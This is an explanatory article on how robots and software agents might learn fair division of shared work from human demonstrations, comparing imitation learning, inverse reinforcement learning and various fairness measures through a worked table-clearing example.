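# How robots and other agents can learn fair division of labour from human demonstrations

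## What it means to learn fairness by watching people work

Robots and software agents can learn to share a job with a person by watching other people share it. A recording of people doing a task is called a demonstration, the people in it are the demonstrators, and the agent that learns from it is the learner. Demonstrations show both how to do the task and the division of labour, or who does which part and how much. People sometimes split work unfairly, and a learner that copies them well will do the same. Researchers have only recently begun to study how a machine could learn the skill without the unfairness, and how to tell from a recording that a split was unfair.

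*Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Londoño, Röfer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a small example. A human and a robot have to tidy a table together, standing on the same side and putting the scattered items into crates at either end. To prepare, the robot watches pairs of people do the job. It studies how they move around each other, as well as larger actions such as which items each person picks up and where they put them. Then it has to take one of the two places at the table itself.

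Londoño and colleagues expect a good pair to divide the work efficiently and fairly. Each person drops the nearby items that belong in the near crate straight into it, and moves the ones that belong in the far crate to the middle of the table, where the partner can take over. Both end up moving about the same number of items. Citing the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 work on shared cooperative activity, Londoño and colleagues hold that people would judge a departure from this pattern unfair. But their drawing of the scene shows two people who differ a good deal in body and in personal attributes, and in the caption they ask whether it is fair for the robot to mimic them uncritically. They think not, and propose that robots learn which behaviour to avoid. All of this is argument, as they recorded no pairs and trained no robot.

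### Copying actions

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes a typical set of demonstrations as a list of trajectories, each with its context. A trajectory alternates between states and actions: how the world was at the start, what the demonstrator did, how the world was after that, and so on. For the robot watching two people at the table, a state would give the position of every item and of both people, and an action would be reaching for an item, carrying it or putting it down. The context might be a description of the task or of the room.

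A recording of people working may not show why they divided the work as they did or how they felt about it. If one person carried eight of the twelve items, the recording shows those eight carries, but it may not show that the partner had a bad shoulder, that the two had agreed on the split beforehand, or that the person who carried eight was annoyed about it.

Imitation learning, in the narrow sense, trains an agent to copy recorded actions. (Gammelli and colleagues call this behaviour cloning and use "imitation learning" for a wider family of methods.) The designer chooses a policy, which is a function from states to actions with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. The designer also chooses a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the policy's action and the demonstrator's in the same state. A computer then adjusts the parameters to make the loss over all the demonstrations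 as small as it can. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train a program to label photographs, with states in place of photographs and actions in place of labels.

The best-known weakness of the method is covariate shift. A small error puts the robot in a state slightly different from any in the recordings, where it makes a larger error, and it soon reaches states far from any the demonstrators encountered. In DAgger, a standard remedy, the robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the robot is retrained on the enlarged data. A partner who works much more slowly than anyone in the recordings produces unfamiliar states, such as items piling up in the middle of the table, so the robot is least reliable with the people one might worry about most. DAgger helps with this only if the expert knows what a fair response to a slow partner would be.

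Gammelli and colleagues also tell designers to ask who the expert is, and whether the expert's behaviour is good enough to copy. Anyone can check whether a pair has sorted the items into the right crates, but there is no such check for whether they split the work fairly. A pair who work quickly and accurately but divide the work unfairly would still pass the usual tests of a good demonstrator.

A robot that copies people faithfully can also learn distinctions that nobody meant to teach. In their survey *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) discuss protected characteristics, attributes such as gender, race or disability on which law or ethics forbids unfavourable treatment. A policy can still reflect such an attribute when it is left out of the data. They warn that a robot that learns to navigate from human trajectories may encode gender, even where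 a person looking at the same trajectories could not tell men from women. If the women in the table recordings carried more than the men, a policy could learn to leave more work to women without any input labelled "gender".

### Inferring a reward function

Instead of copying the demonstrators, an agent can try to infer what they were trying to achieve. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which an agent tries to maximise over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inferring the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The learner can then compute its own plan for maximising that reward function.

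Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly, using an expert's routes as examples. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has nothing to copy at junctions the expert never passed. With IRL, the robot can learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply this on streets that aren't in the recordings. The gain is even larger when the learner and demonstrator have different bodies, because the best action for a person with two hands may be a poor one for a robot with a single gripper.

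However, the inference has no unique answer. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. The table gives a more realistic case. Suppose twelve items are spread evenly across it and two people move six each. They may both care about equal shares, or they may simply take what is within reach. In the scene that Londoño and colleagues describe, the efficient division is also the fair one, so a hundred demonstrations with evenly spread items could not distinguish the two explanations. Demonstrations with nearly everything at one end of the table could, because someone who cares about equal shares would then act differently from someone who only takes what is near.

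Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principled way to choose among the explanations. They describe each complete course of action, ζ, by a list of totals called features, f(ζ). For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns. For the table, they might be the number of items someone carried the whole length of it, and the gap between the two people's item counts. The reward of a course of action is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ, and its probability is

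P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all possible courses of action, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two plans with the same reward are equally likely, and every extra unit of reward multiplies a plan's probability by about 2.7. So better plans are exponentially likelier, but demonstrators can still make mistakes. Say the gap in item counts has a weight of −0.5 and nothing else matters. A plan with a six–six split has a reward of 0, a plan with an eight–four split has a reward of −2, and the even plan is about 7.4 times as likely as the uneven one. (Where chance plays a part, because items slip or roll, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the probabilities of those accidents, and the formula becomes an approximation.)

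The agent looks for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. Starting from a guess, it computes the average features those weights would produce, compares them with the averages in the recordings, and shifts the weights by the difference. It repeats this until the averages agree. Many distributions over plans would match the demonstrators' averages, and this procedure finds the one with maximum entropy, which is as close to uniform as the match allows.

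Under this stopping rule, if the demonstrators' item counts differ by four on average and the gap is one of the features, the fitted model will also produce an average gap of four. Nothing in the mathematics moves the gap towards zero, because "better" in this model means better by a reward function that the learner fitted to these demonstrators.

The method describes human habits well. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The drivers evidently had preferences beyond speed, and the method found some of them. Predicting taxi routes did not require judging whether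 those preferences were good.

The usual model behind IRL, the Markov decision process, has one agent in a world that otherwise follows fixed rules. This can describe a taxi driver choosing a road, but not two people sharing a chore at a table. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the model has to treat any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A Markov game removes this restriction. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions together, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own rewards, with later rewards counting for less. At the table, both people move the same items, but one may dislike carrying more than the other does,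 and one may also mind the other having to carry. Separate reward functions can represent these preferences. Littman solved only the game of two agents with directly opposed goals, and noted that this leaves out cooperation, which includes sharing a chore.

### Habit, norm and justified norm

Two people who share a chore both want it done, and each may prefer the other to do more of it. Game theorists call a situation that mixes common and conflicting interests a mixed-motive game. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, these are the situations in which people need social norms. A fairness norm is a group's standard for how its members should share work or benefits. A learner may divide work as the norm requires without having learned the norm itself.

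Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argues against identifying a norm with a recurrent pattern of behaviour. She writes that a purely behavioural account could not distinguish shared criteria of fairness from the collective morning habit of brushing one's teeth. She brushes her teeth whatever others do, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. For her, a social norm exists when enough people believe that it applies to a kind of situation, expect enough others to follow it there, and prefer to follow it themselves on that condition. A camera over the table does not record these beliefs and expectations.

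People's behaviour does not always show which norms they hold. Bicchieri imagines a culture in which many people personally condemn bribery and the law forbids it, but bribes are still common. Someone who learned only from what people did would learn to bribe. Prohibitions are even harder to learn from observation, because obeying one means not doing something. If no demonstrator ever reaches into the partner's half of the table, they may be following a rule of good manners, or they may be unable to reach that far. Bicchieri also discusses the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers described in Colin Turnbull's 1972 study. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and claim a favour later, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the catch. Recordings of the Ik would show people who neither share nor help, even though they hid because they believed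 a norm of sharing and returning favours was in force.

Some norms may not deserve to be followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many are inefficient and even widely unpopular, and Bicchieri adds that harmful ones are hard to get rid of once established. A group may sincerely believe that the newest member, or the women, should do most of the clearing up. A learner that recovered this belief exactly would have learned the group's fairness norm but could still be unfair to those members.

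Even a good norm can give the wrong result in a case it does not fit. Londoño and colleagues consider a pair in which one person has a physical disability and cannot move as many items in the same time. The split is unfair by the equal-numbers standard, though neither person has treated the other badly. The partner may eventually lean into the disabled person's space and take some of the remaining items. The same movement might come across as impatience with a different partner, and between a man and a woman it might even express discrimination. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) uses two definitions of fairness, equal shares and equal effort, which can also conflict for such a pair, since moving four items may take one person as much effort as moving eight takes the other.

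A robot that copied its demonstrators perfectly, with unlimited recordings, no errors and no covariate shift, would divide the work just as they do, in the same proportions and with the same exceptions. It still would not have learned what they think is fair, because the same eight–four split can result from resentment, agreement or indifference. It also would not have learned what is fair, because that depends on needs and reasons outside the recordings, which more of the same footage would not add.

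Inferring a reward function gets closer to people's reasons, but its guarantees concern performance. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is about as much as one could ask when the learner is acquiring a skill, but it doesn't ensure a fair division of labour. If the expert's reward includes avoiding the heavy items, then avoiding them counts towards the performance the learner is guaranteed to approach.

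To share work fairly, a robot needs more than good recordings. Its designers need a way to measure how fair a division is, and the robot has to infer from people's behaviour what rule, or what concern for the other person, guided it. Someone also has to screen the demonstrations for unfair ones, and either drop them or use them as examples of what not to do. The robot then has to apply what it has learned in a new setting, with a partner who appears in none of the recordings.

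## Measuring whether a division of labour is fair

A fairness measure is a formula that scores how fair a division is. Economists, computer scientists and roboticists have proposed many, and they give different results even for very simple jobs.

Suppose two people, A and B, have 24 identical items to clear from a table. A moves four items a minute and B moves two. Each item requires one unit of effort from A and three from B, perhaps because B has a bad shoulder. They start together, and each works without a break until their share is gone. If A clears a items and B clears b, A works for a/4 minutes and uses a units of effort, while B works for b/2 minutes and uses 3b.

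| Items (A/B) | Minutes worked (A/B) | Table clear after | Effort (A/B) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/12 | 3 / 6 | 6 minutes | 12 / 36 | 48 |
| 16/8 | 4 / 4 | 4 minutes | 16 / 24 | 40 |
| 18/6 | 4.5 / 3 | 4.5 minutes | 18 / 18 | 36 |
| 24/0 | 6 / 0 | 6 minutes | 24 / 0 | 24 |

The last row takes the least total effort, because each item that A takes over from B saves two units. Few people would call it fair for that reason alone, so total effort is not an adequate measure of fairness.

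### Equal counts, equal time and equal effort

The simplest rule gives everyone the same number of items. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* has a formula for this, which scores the division separately for each team member i:

f_i = −| T/N − T_i |

Here T is the number of subtasks, N is the size of the team and T_i is the number of subtasks that member i does. A 12/12 split gets the best possible score, 0. A 16/8 split scores −4 for both people, since each is four items away from an even share. B has good reason to object to the 12/12 split, having worked twice as long as A and spent three times the effort. A could reply that they had agreed to do half each, and that each did half.

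Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021), in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, also record who did more. They subtract one person's count from the other's and divide by an even share, so a 16/8 split scores 0.67 and an 8/16 split scores −0.67. Their teams consist of two people and a robot, but they compare only the two people, reasoning that people compare themselves with other people more readily than with a robot.

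Equal time means that a/4 = b/2, which gives 16/8. This is also the quickest division, since nobody stands idle while the other finishes. But B still spends 24 units of effort to A's 16, and A may resent moving two items for every one of B's. (Chang and colleagues have a measure called Equality of Time, but it concerns the robot's time. It compares how long the robot spends on the same kind of task as each person, so a team could do well on it while one person did most of the work.)

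Equal effort means that a = 3b, so A moves 18 items and B moves 6. Now A has reason to complain, having moved three times as many items as B and worked 50% longer. The job also takes half a minute longer than necessary. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* scores equal effort with the same formula as equal counts, but replaces the number of subtasks with the distance each member travels.

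### Shares by ability, and the worst-off first

Many people would say that those who can do more should do more. If c_i is the ability of person i, their share of T items is then

T · c_i / (c_1 + … + c_N)

The difficulty is deciding how to measure ability, c. If c is speed, it is 4 for A and 2 for B, and the rule gives a 16/8 split, the same as equal time. If c is the number of items a person can move for one unit of effort, it is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, and the rule gives an 18/6 split, the same as equal effort. So with only one kind of task, the rule adds nothing new until someone decides what counts as ability. Under either definition, A can also complain that being good at a job only gets a person more of it to do.

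When there are several kinds of task, fairness also depends on who does which. In the 2021 study, Chang and colleagues describe a restaurant team with six boxes to move and six bunches of flowers to cut. Chris is best at moving boxes and Pat is best at cutting flowers. Their measure, Equality of Capability, is the fraction of the boxes that Chris moves minus the fraction of the flowers that Pat cuts. If Chris moves three boxes and Pat cuts all six bunches, it is −0.5, even if they complete the same number of tasks overall. Chang and colleagues count this as unfair to Pat, who has done a larger share of the work that suits Pat than Chris has of the work that suits Chris. This seems to conflict with the measure's premise that people prefer work they are good at, which implies that the division is unfair to Chris instead.

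Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, replace the single best task with a score between 0 and 1 for each person's capability at each kind of task. For two people, the measure is

F_c = Σ_j (c_1j · T_1j − c_2j · T_2j) / (½ · Σ_j (T_1j + T_2j))

The sums run over the kinds of task, j, where c_1j is the first person's capability at kind j and T_1j is the number of rounds of it they get. F_p has the same form with preferences in place of capabilities, and the overall unfairness is |F_c + F_p| / 2. Because the addition comes before the absolute value, a capability imbalance against one person can cancel a preference imbalance against the other.

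This formula is also easy to misuse. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a round was up to 30 seconds of decorating cookies on a screen, so capability times rounds is roughly a person's output, and F_c is zero when the outputs are equal, which at the table means 12/12. But if someone entered numbers of items instead of lengths of time, with a capability of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, F_c would be zero at 8/16, with the slower person carrying twice as many items. After a trial with six participants, Chang and colleagues concluded that the measure may not match what team members find fair, and they designed another.

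A maximin rule picks the division that is best for whoever ends up worst off. If u_i is how well person i does, the rule maximises the smallest u_i. With effort as the burden, the worst-off person spends the larger of a and 3b, which is smallest at 18/6. With minutes as the burden, the answer is 16/8. These are also the equal-effort and equal-time divisions, and the rules differ only when no division of the items makes the burdens equal. Suppose eight of the items are B's medicines, which only B may handle. B then spends at least 24 units of effort, and A spends at most 16 on the rest. A could make the effort equal by wasting eight units, say by carrying plates back and forth, and a strict equal-effort measure would score that as an improvement. The maximin rule would not, because B would still spend 24 units.

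Maximin has the opposite fault, in that it doesn't account for how much the better-off person gives up. If A had to put in five extra units of effort to save B one, the rule would still require it as long as B remained worse off.

### Envy-freeness

Economists and computer scientists who study fair division, the problem of sharing out a set of things among people who value them differently, have their own standards. They call the things "goods" if people want them and "chores" if they don't. *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores with Surplus* (2023) gives each person i a disutility function d_i, which measures how much i dislikes any set of chores, and which in the simplest case just adds up the dislike of each chore in the set. If X_i is the set that i gets, the division is envy-free when, for every pair of people i and j,

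d_i(X_i) ≤ d_i(X_j)

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's chores than their own. *Asymptotic Fair Division* (2025) pairs this standard with proportionality, which requires that each of n people find their own chores at most 1/n as burdensome as all the chores together. Proportionality here does not mean shares in proportion to ability. The two standards are equivalent when there are two people and the burden of a set of chores is the sum of the burdens of the individual chores.

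At the table, only 12/12 is envy-free, even with B's shoulder, because each person judges both loads by how hard they would be for that person. B's own twelve items come to 36 units for B, and A's twelve would too, so B has nothing to envy. At 18/6, A would gladly swap loads with B. Envy-freeness only tests whether someone would prefer the other's load, so it misses B's complaint that an equal load is harder on B's body than on A's.

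Envy-freeness doesn't require comparing effort between people, because each person considers only their own dislikes. Equal effort does require B's three units and A's one to be on the same scale, which is hard to establish for two different people. Envy-freeness is also especially useful when the chores differ. Suppose that twelve items are heavy and twelve are light, that any item takes A one unit of effort, and that a light item takes B one unit and a heavy one five. All 24 would still take B 72 units. If A takes the heavy items and B the light ones, each spends twelve units and neither wants to swap.

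Envy-freeness is often impossible to achieve. If two people split 25 identical items to carry, one has to carry at least thirteen and would rather have the other's share. Researchers therefore use weaker versions, such as envy-freeness up to one item, which allows envy that would vanish if the envious person had one chore fewer. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes another, the maximin share, in its summary of fairness notions. It guarantees each person a share at least as good as the best they could secure by dividing everything themselves and then getting the worst part. With 25 items, that part would have thirteen, so a 13/12 split passes both tests.

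### Inequity aversion

The measures so far score a division from outside. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, modelled how the people inside it feel. Their subject was inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, whether one has less or more than the other. For two people with money payoffs x_i and x_j, person i has the utility

U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

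Only one of the last two terms can be above zero at a time. The α term measures the pain of being behind, and the β term measures the discomfort of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At β = 1 they would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other person 1.25 dollars.

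To choose realistic values for α and β, Fehr and Schmidt looked at experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Responders often reject low offers, and in the model a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), so someone with α = 1 insists on at least a third of the money. To fit the ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt chose a population in which α is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for 10 per cent, while β is 0 for 30 per cent, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent. They then checked that these figures roughly fitted other games, a test they call crude.

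The model can be applied to the table by counting each unit of effort as a payoff of −1, though Fehr and Schmidt fitted it only to money. When A takes an item from B, A's effort rises by one unit and B's falls by three, so A's lead shrinks by four. A gains from this if 4β > 1, that is, if β > 0.25. An A with β = 0.6 gets −26.4 from 12/12, −20.8 from 16/8 and −18 from 18/6, and so prefers 18/6, the equal-effort division. An A with β = 0 would leave all 24 items to B. An A with β = 0.25, like nearly a third of the assumed population, gets −18 from all three divisions and has no preference among them.

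Once A is doing more than 18 items, B is ahead, and taking an item back leaves B three units worse off while closing the gap by four. B would do this willingly only with a β above 0.75, which is higher than anyone's in the assumed population. So if A and B both have β = 0.6, A prefers an 18/6 split and B prefers 24/0, although they dislike inequality equally. The formula describes what a person wants, which includes doing less work, so it isn't an impartial measure of whether the split is fair.

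The model has two other limits that matter for a robot. Because its terms are linear, it predicts extreme choices. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give the other, it predicts that people give half or nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 per cent gave something in between. They suggest curving the β term to fix this. The aversion is also self-centred. With more than two people, each person compares themselves with every other and averages the results, but doesn't care about inequality among the others. A robot with this utility that was only watching A and B would ignore the gap between them.

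### What a robot can observe

The measures that take most account of B's shoulder need the observations that are hardest to make.

A camera can count items fairly well, but someone has to decide how to credit the items that both people handle. In the scene that Londoño and colleagues describe, one person often moves an item to the middle of the table and the other puts it in the crate. That could count as one item for each of them, half an item each, or one item for whoever finished it. Counting also treats a teaspoon and a casserole dish alike. Time is just as easy to record, but someone has to decide whether waiting counts as work. Suppose each person handles 12 items, and A finishes after three minutes and then waits three more for B. If waiting counts, both have worked for six minutes, and the split is equal in time as well as in number.

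Effort is harder to measure. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* uses distance travelled as a stand-in, which a robot can measure, though people who only watched simulated teams showed no preference for equal distances. If the items all travel about equally far, equal distance at this table means a 12/12 split, which is the same as equal counts and ignores B's shoulder. Direct estimates of strain can also be wrong. If the robot estimates that each item takes B two units of effort when it really takes three, it will calculate 16/8 as the equal-effort division, and B will exert 24 units to A's 16.

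Ability can be measured by testing people. In the cookie experiment, Chang and colleagues had each participant do practice rounds and used their average speed. The 2021 study didn't need a test, because the people in it were animated characters who announced what they were best at, and every task took the same time. A robot that has only a recording of two people at work can't test them. It can see that B is slow, but B may be tired, careful, new to the job or unwilling. And if slow people get fewer items, people have a reason to work slowly while the robot is watching.

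Ability also changes during the work. Ali, Tilbury and Robert (2022), in *Considerations for Task Allocation in Human-Robot Teams*, list fatigue among the factors that existing task-assignment methods include, and name unknown and changing capabilities as an area that needs more work. Suppose B's first four items take three units each and every later one takes five. An 18/6 division then takes B 22 units and A 18, so it stops being fair before they finish.

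Envy-freeness needs no sensor at all if the robot can ask each person whether they would swap. With a silent recording it can't ask.

### Equal treatment with unequal effects

A robot that measures people's speed and strain collects information closely tied to disability, age and sex. One response, called fairness through unawareness, is to withhold protected characteristics from the algorithm so that it can't treat people differently because of them. Londoño and colleagues say current legislation takes this approach.

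Withholding the label "disabled" from the robot can help, because a robot that knows only that B is disabled might assume that B is slow when B isn't. In their survey of robot learning, Londoño and colleagues mention a navigation robot with gender-specific behaviour, a design that could apply a stereotype to everyone the robot meets. But withholding the label isn't enough, because B's pace is a good clue to B's disability. To keep the robot unaware of the disability, a designer would have to remove pace as well, and then the robot could do little but ask for twelve items each.

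The other objection is that equal treatment can have unequal effects, which lawyers call disparate impact. A rule that assigns everyone twelve items treats them alike regardless of disability, but under it B works twice as long as A.

La Malfa and colleagues offer three ways to measure such effects in groups of software agents that learn by trial and error. The measures come from research on algorithms that make decisions about people. Each agent either has or lacks a sensitive attribute, a characteristic that should not affect how well it does. In one of their simulated games, the agents grow and gather berries, and the sensitive attribute is slowness. Half of the agents can move only every second turn, which puts them in much the same position as B.

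Demographic parity holds if agents with the attribute get the same reward on average as those without it, and the size of any violation is the difference between the two averages. At the table, with effort as a negative reward and B as the only slow worker, the difference is 24 for a 12/12 split, 8 for 16/8 and 0 for 18/6. Counterfactual fairness compares each agent's expected reward with what it would get if everyone's attribute were reversed, and adds up the changes. If A were slow and B fast, a 12/12 split would have A spend 36 units of effort instead of 12 and B 12 instead of 36, a total change of 48. Under the equal-effort rule, they would also swap loads, so each would still spend 18 units and the change would be zero.

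The third measure, conditional statistical parity, requires equal averages only among agents who share some legitimate characteristic, such as their job or the length of their shift. This can be reasonable, but it depends heavily on which characteristics the designer considers legitimate. If disability is the sensitive attribute and speed is a legitimate characteristic, the measure compares disabled people only with equally slow people who aren't disabled. It never compares A with B, so B's extra three minutes don't affect the result.

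La Malfa and colleagues trained agents with a penalty for these differences, which made their behaviour fairer by all three measures but somewhat less efficient. Their agents were simulated, so they could read the rewards exactly. A robot in somebody's kitchen has no such access to rewards, and it has too few cases to compare. Londoño and colleagues note that an institution's decisions can be checked statistically, but that there may be nothing to compare when a single user teaches a robot a new task. Averages can also hide unfairness within a group, since the average workload of disabled workers may match everyone else's even if one of them does everything and another does nothing.

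### Context, history, consent and procedure

Several of these writers doubt that any one formula could be right everywhere. *Fairness and Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a workshop proposal, says fairness is hard to define because it depends on context, and Chang and colleagues (2021) add that it depends on people's preferences. It also varies between cultures. Fehr and Schmidt explain that their own formula could take an equal split as its standard because people in a laboratory arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. None of these conditions holds for two flatmates clearing a table. Outside the laboratory, Fehr and Schmidt write, the standard comes out of complicated social comparisons, and finding it is an empirical question.

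Whether a split is fair may depend on what the flatmates did earlier. Suppose B has just cooked, which took 20 units of effort. If the evening's effort should be equal, A ought to clear 23 items and B only one, which comes to 23 units each. A robot that began recording when the clearing up started would see a 23/1 split and mistake it for exploitation. Whether to count earlier work, and how far back, depends on the flatmates' relationship. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence from Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman that people care about inequality to a different degree with a friend than with a stranger in a business deal.

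Whether a division is fair can also depend on consent. B may want to carry twelve items because a physiotherapist recommended it, or A may have offered to do everything because it's B's birthday. A measure based only on items, minutes and effort gives the same score whether B volunteered or had no choice. But agreement doesn't guarantee fairness, since the newest member of a group may agree to do the unpleasant work because refusing would be worse.

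The formulas above all measure distributive fairness, or who ends up with what. Procedural fairness concerns how the division came about: who decided, whether the others had a say, and whether the same rule would have applied if the roles were reversed. If B loses a coin toss to A, B may accept a share that B would have found insulting if A had simply assigned it.

Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1995 study by Sally Blount in which people played the ultimatum game with offers chosen either by the proposer or by a random device, and responders knew when the device had chosen. Some responders rejected unequal offers in both conditions, so they minded the outcome itself. But they demanded noticeably more when a person had chosen the offer. In the terms of the model, α had changed although the money was the same, so a value of α estimated in one setting may not hold in another. However, Fehr and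 Schmidt also cite two 1997 studies by Bolton, Brandts and co-workers that found no such effect of intentions.

### Gross cases

Londoño and colleagues accept most of this. They think perfectly fair behaviour may be impossible, but that a rough standard is still useful because a robot could at least avoid imitating grossly unfair demonstrations. They argue that people who can't agree on what is fair often agree on what is unfair, citing sources from philosophy, law and psychology.

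The table gives the argument some support. The rules above recommend divisions from 12/12 to 18/6. They conflict within that range, but outside it they agree on who has done too much. If A moves six items and B moves eighteen, A works for a minute and a half and B for nine minutes, and A spends 6 units of effort to B's 54. B has done too much by count, time, effort and envy. The robot can work this out by counting the items, as long as it knows that B is slower and more easily strained. It doesn't need to know whether an item takes B three units of effort or two. It may still be wrong about a particular pair, if B owed A a favour, but it would have good reason to be suspicious of the recording.

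A rough standard works less well against small unfairnesses that repeat. Suppose B works with a hundred partners, and each partner insists that the two of them take twelve items apiece. Every recording falls within the disputed range, but over the hundred jobs B works for ten hours and the partners work for five hours in total.

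## Inferring a fairness rule or a concern for others from behaviour

A robot that watches two people share a job can compare their division of the work with what different fairness rules would have produced, and pick the rule that fits best. It can also try to estimate how much each person cares about the other. Either way, the designer has to consider identifiability, which is whether the data could, in principle, single out one explanation.

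### Which rule explains a 16/8 split?

Suppose the robot watches A and B clear the 24 items, and A moves 16 while B moves 8. As before, A moves four items a minute and uses one unit of effort per item, while B moves two a minute and uses three units per item. They might be aiming for equal counts (12/12), equal time (16/8) or equal effort (18/6).

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh such explanations. The learner gives each one a prior, which is the probability it assigns before seeing the recording. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the recorded behaviour would be if that explanation were true. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posteriors.

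People rarely hit a target exactly, so the likelihood should leave room for error. One simple choice is to let the probability that A moves a items fall with the distance from the rule's target, a*:

P(a | rule) ∝ exp(−0.5 · |a − a*|)

Each item away from the target then makes a division about 40% less likely. With equal priors, a single recording of a 16/8 split gives these results:

| Rule | Target (A/B) | Prior | Likelihood of 16/8 | Posterior |
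|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 12/12 | 33% | 0.03 | 9% |
| Equal time | 16/8 | 33% | 0.25 | 66% |
| Equal effort | 18/6 | 33% | 0.09 | 25% |

Equal time is much more probable than the other two rules on the list, but a 16/8 split is also the quickest way to clear the table, so A and B may have wanted only to finish quickly, without considering fairness. If the learner adds haste as a fourth explanation, with the same target as equal time and a prior of 25% for each explanation, then equal time and haste both end up at 40%, equal effort at 15% and equal counts at 5%. A second recording of a 16/8 split raises equal time and haste to 46% each, and a thousand more would raise them to 50% each. More recordings can't separate the two, because both give every recording the same likelihood, so the odds between them stay where the prior set them.

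A different job can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that only A can reach 20 of the items, and either of them can reach the other four. A needs five minutes for the 20, so the quickest plan leaves the four to B, who finishes after two minutes. The fairness rules give the same 20/4 split, since B has done less than A by count, time and effort but can't take any more items. The explanations make different predictions about what B will do with the remaining three minutes.

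Say there is also a rack of glasses to dry, and drying a glass takes B as much time and effort as clearing an item. Drying glasses won't clear the table any sooner, so if B only wants to finish quickly, B has no reason to start. If B wants equal effort, B would dry for 80 seconds, which brings B's total to 20 units, the same as A's. If B wants equal time, B would dry for all three minutes. B would do the same if B wants equal counts, because B would still be ten items behind when A finished.

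If people in a hurry pick up the cloth one time in five, just to keep busy, and people who want equal time pick it up four times in five, one recording of B drying glasses changes the odds of equal time against haste from 1:1 to 4:1. The thousand recordings of the ordinary table could not do that, so which jobs the robot watches matters more than how many.

Even then, the calculation divides all the probability among the explanations someone listed. If A did more because B had cooked, and nobody listed that reason, the learner will still give one of the other explanations a high posterior. The calculation also treats the pair as a single demonstrator, although A may have wanted equal time while B only went along with it.

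### Learning the weights of several standards

People may care about several standards at once and trade them off. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such a trade-off from decisions about people. Their demonstrations are yes-or-no decisions, such as which applicants a university admitted, together with each applicant's group and whether the applicant was in fact qualified. In their main example, the expert who made the decisions maximises

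R = w₁ · accuracy − w₂ · (gap in acceptance rates) − w₃ · (gap in acceptance rates among the qualified)

Both gaps are between the two groups. The learner has to find the weights.

The learner starts with an arbitrary set of decisions and computes the accuracy and the gaps of these and of the expert's decisions. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two classes of points, then finds the weights under which the expert's decisions outscore the learner's by the widest margin. The learner works out the best decisions under those weights, adds their accuracy and gaps to its list of attempts, and looks for new weights that separate the expert from the whole list. It stops when the margin is very small or begins to grow, and keeps the weights that gave the smallest margin. It can then apply them to a new dataset that has no expert decisions.

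Blandin and Kash tested this on two datasets about people's incomes and one about house prices. They report that the method recovered the expert's preferences, and that the learned weights produced fair decisions when the population changed and even when the subject changed. They describe the work as a test of feasibility and do not claim to have found the best method.

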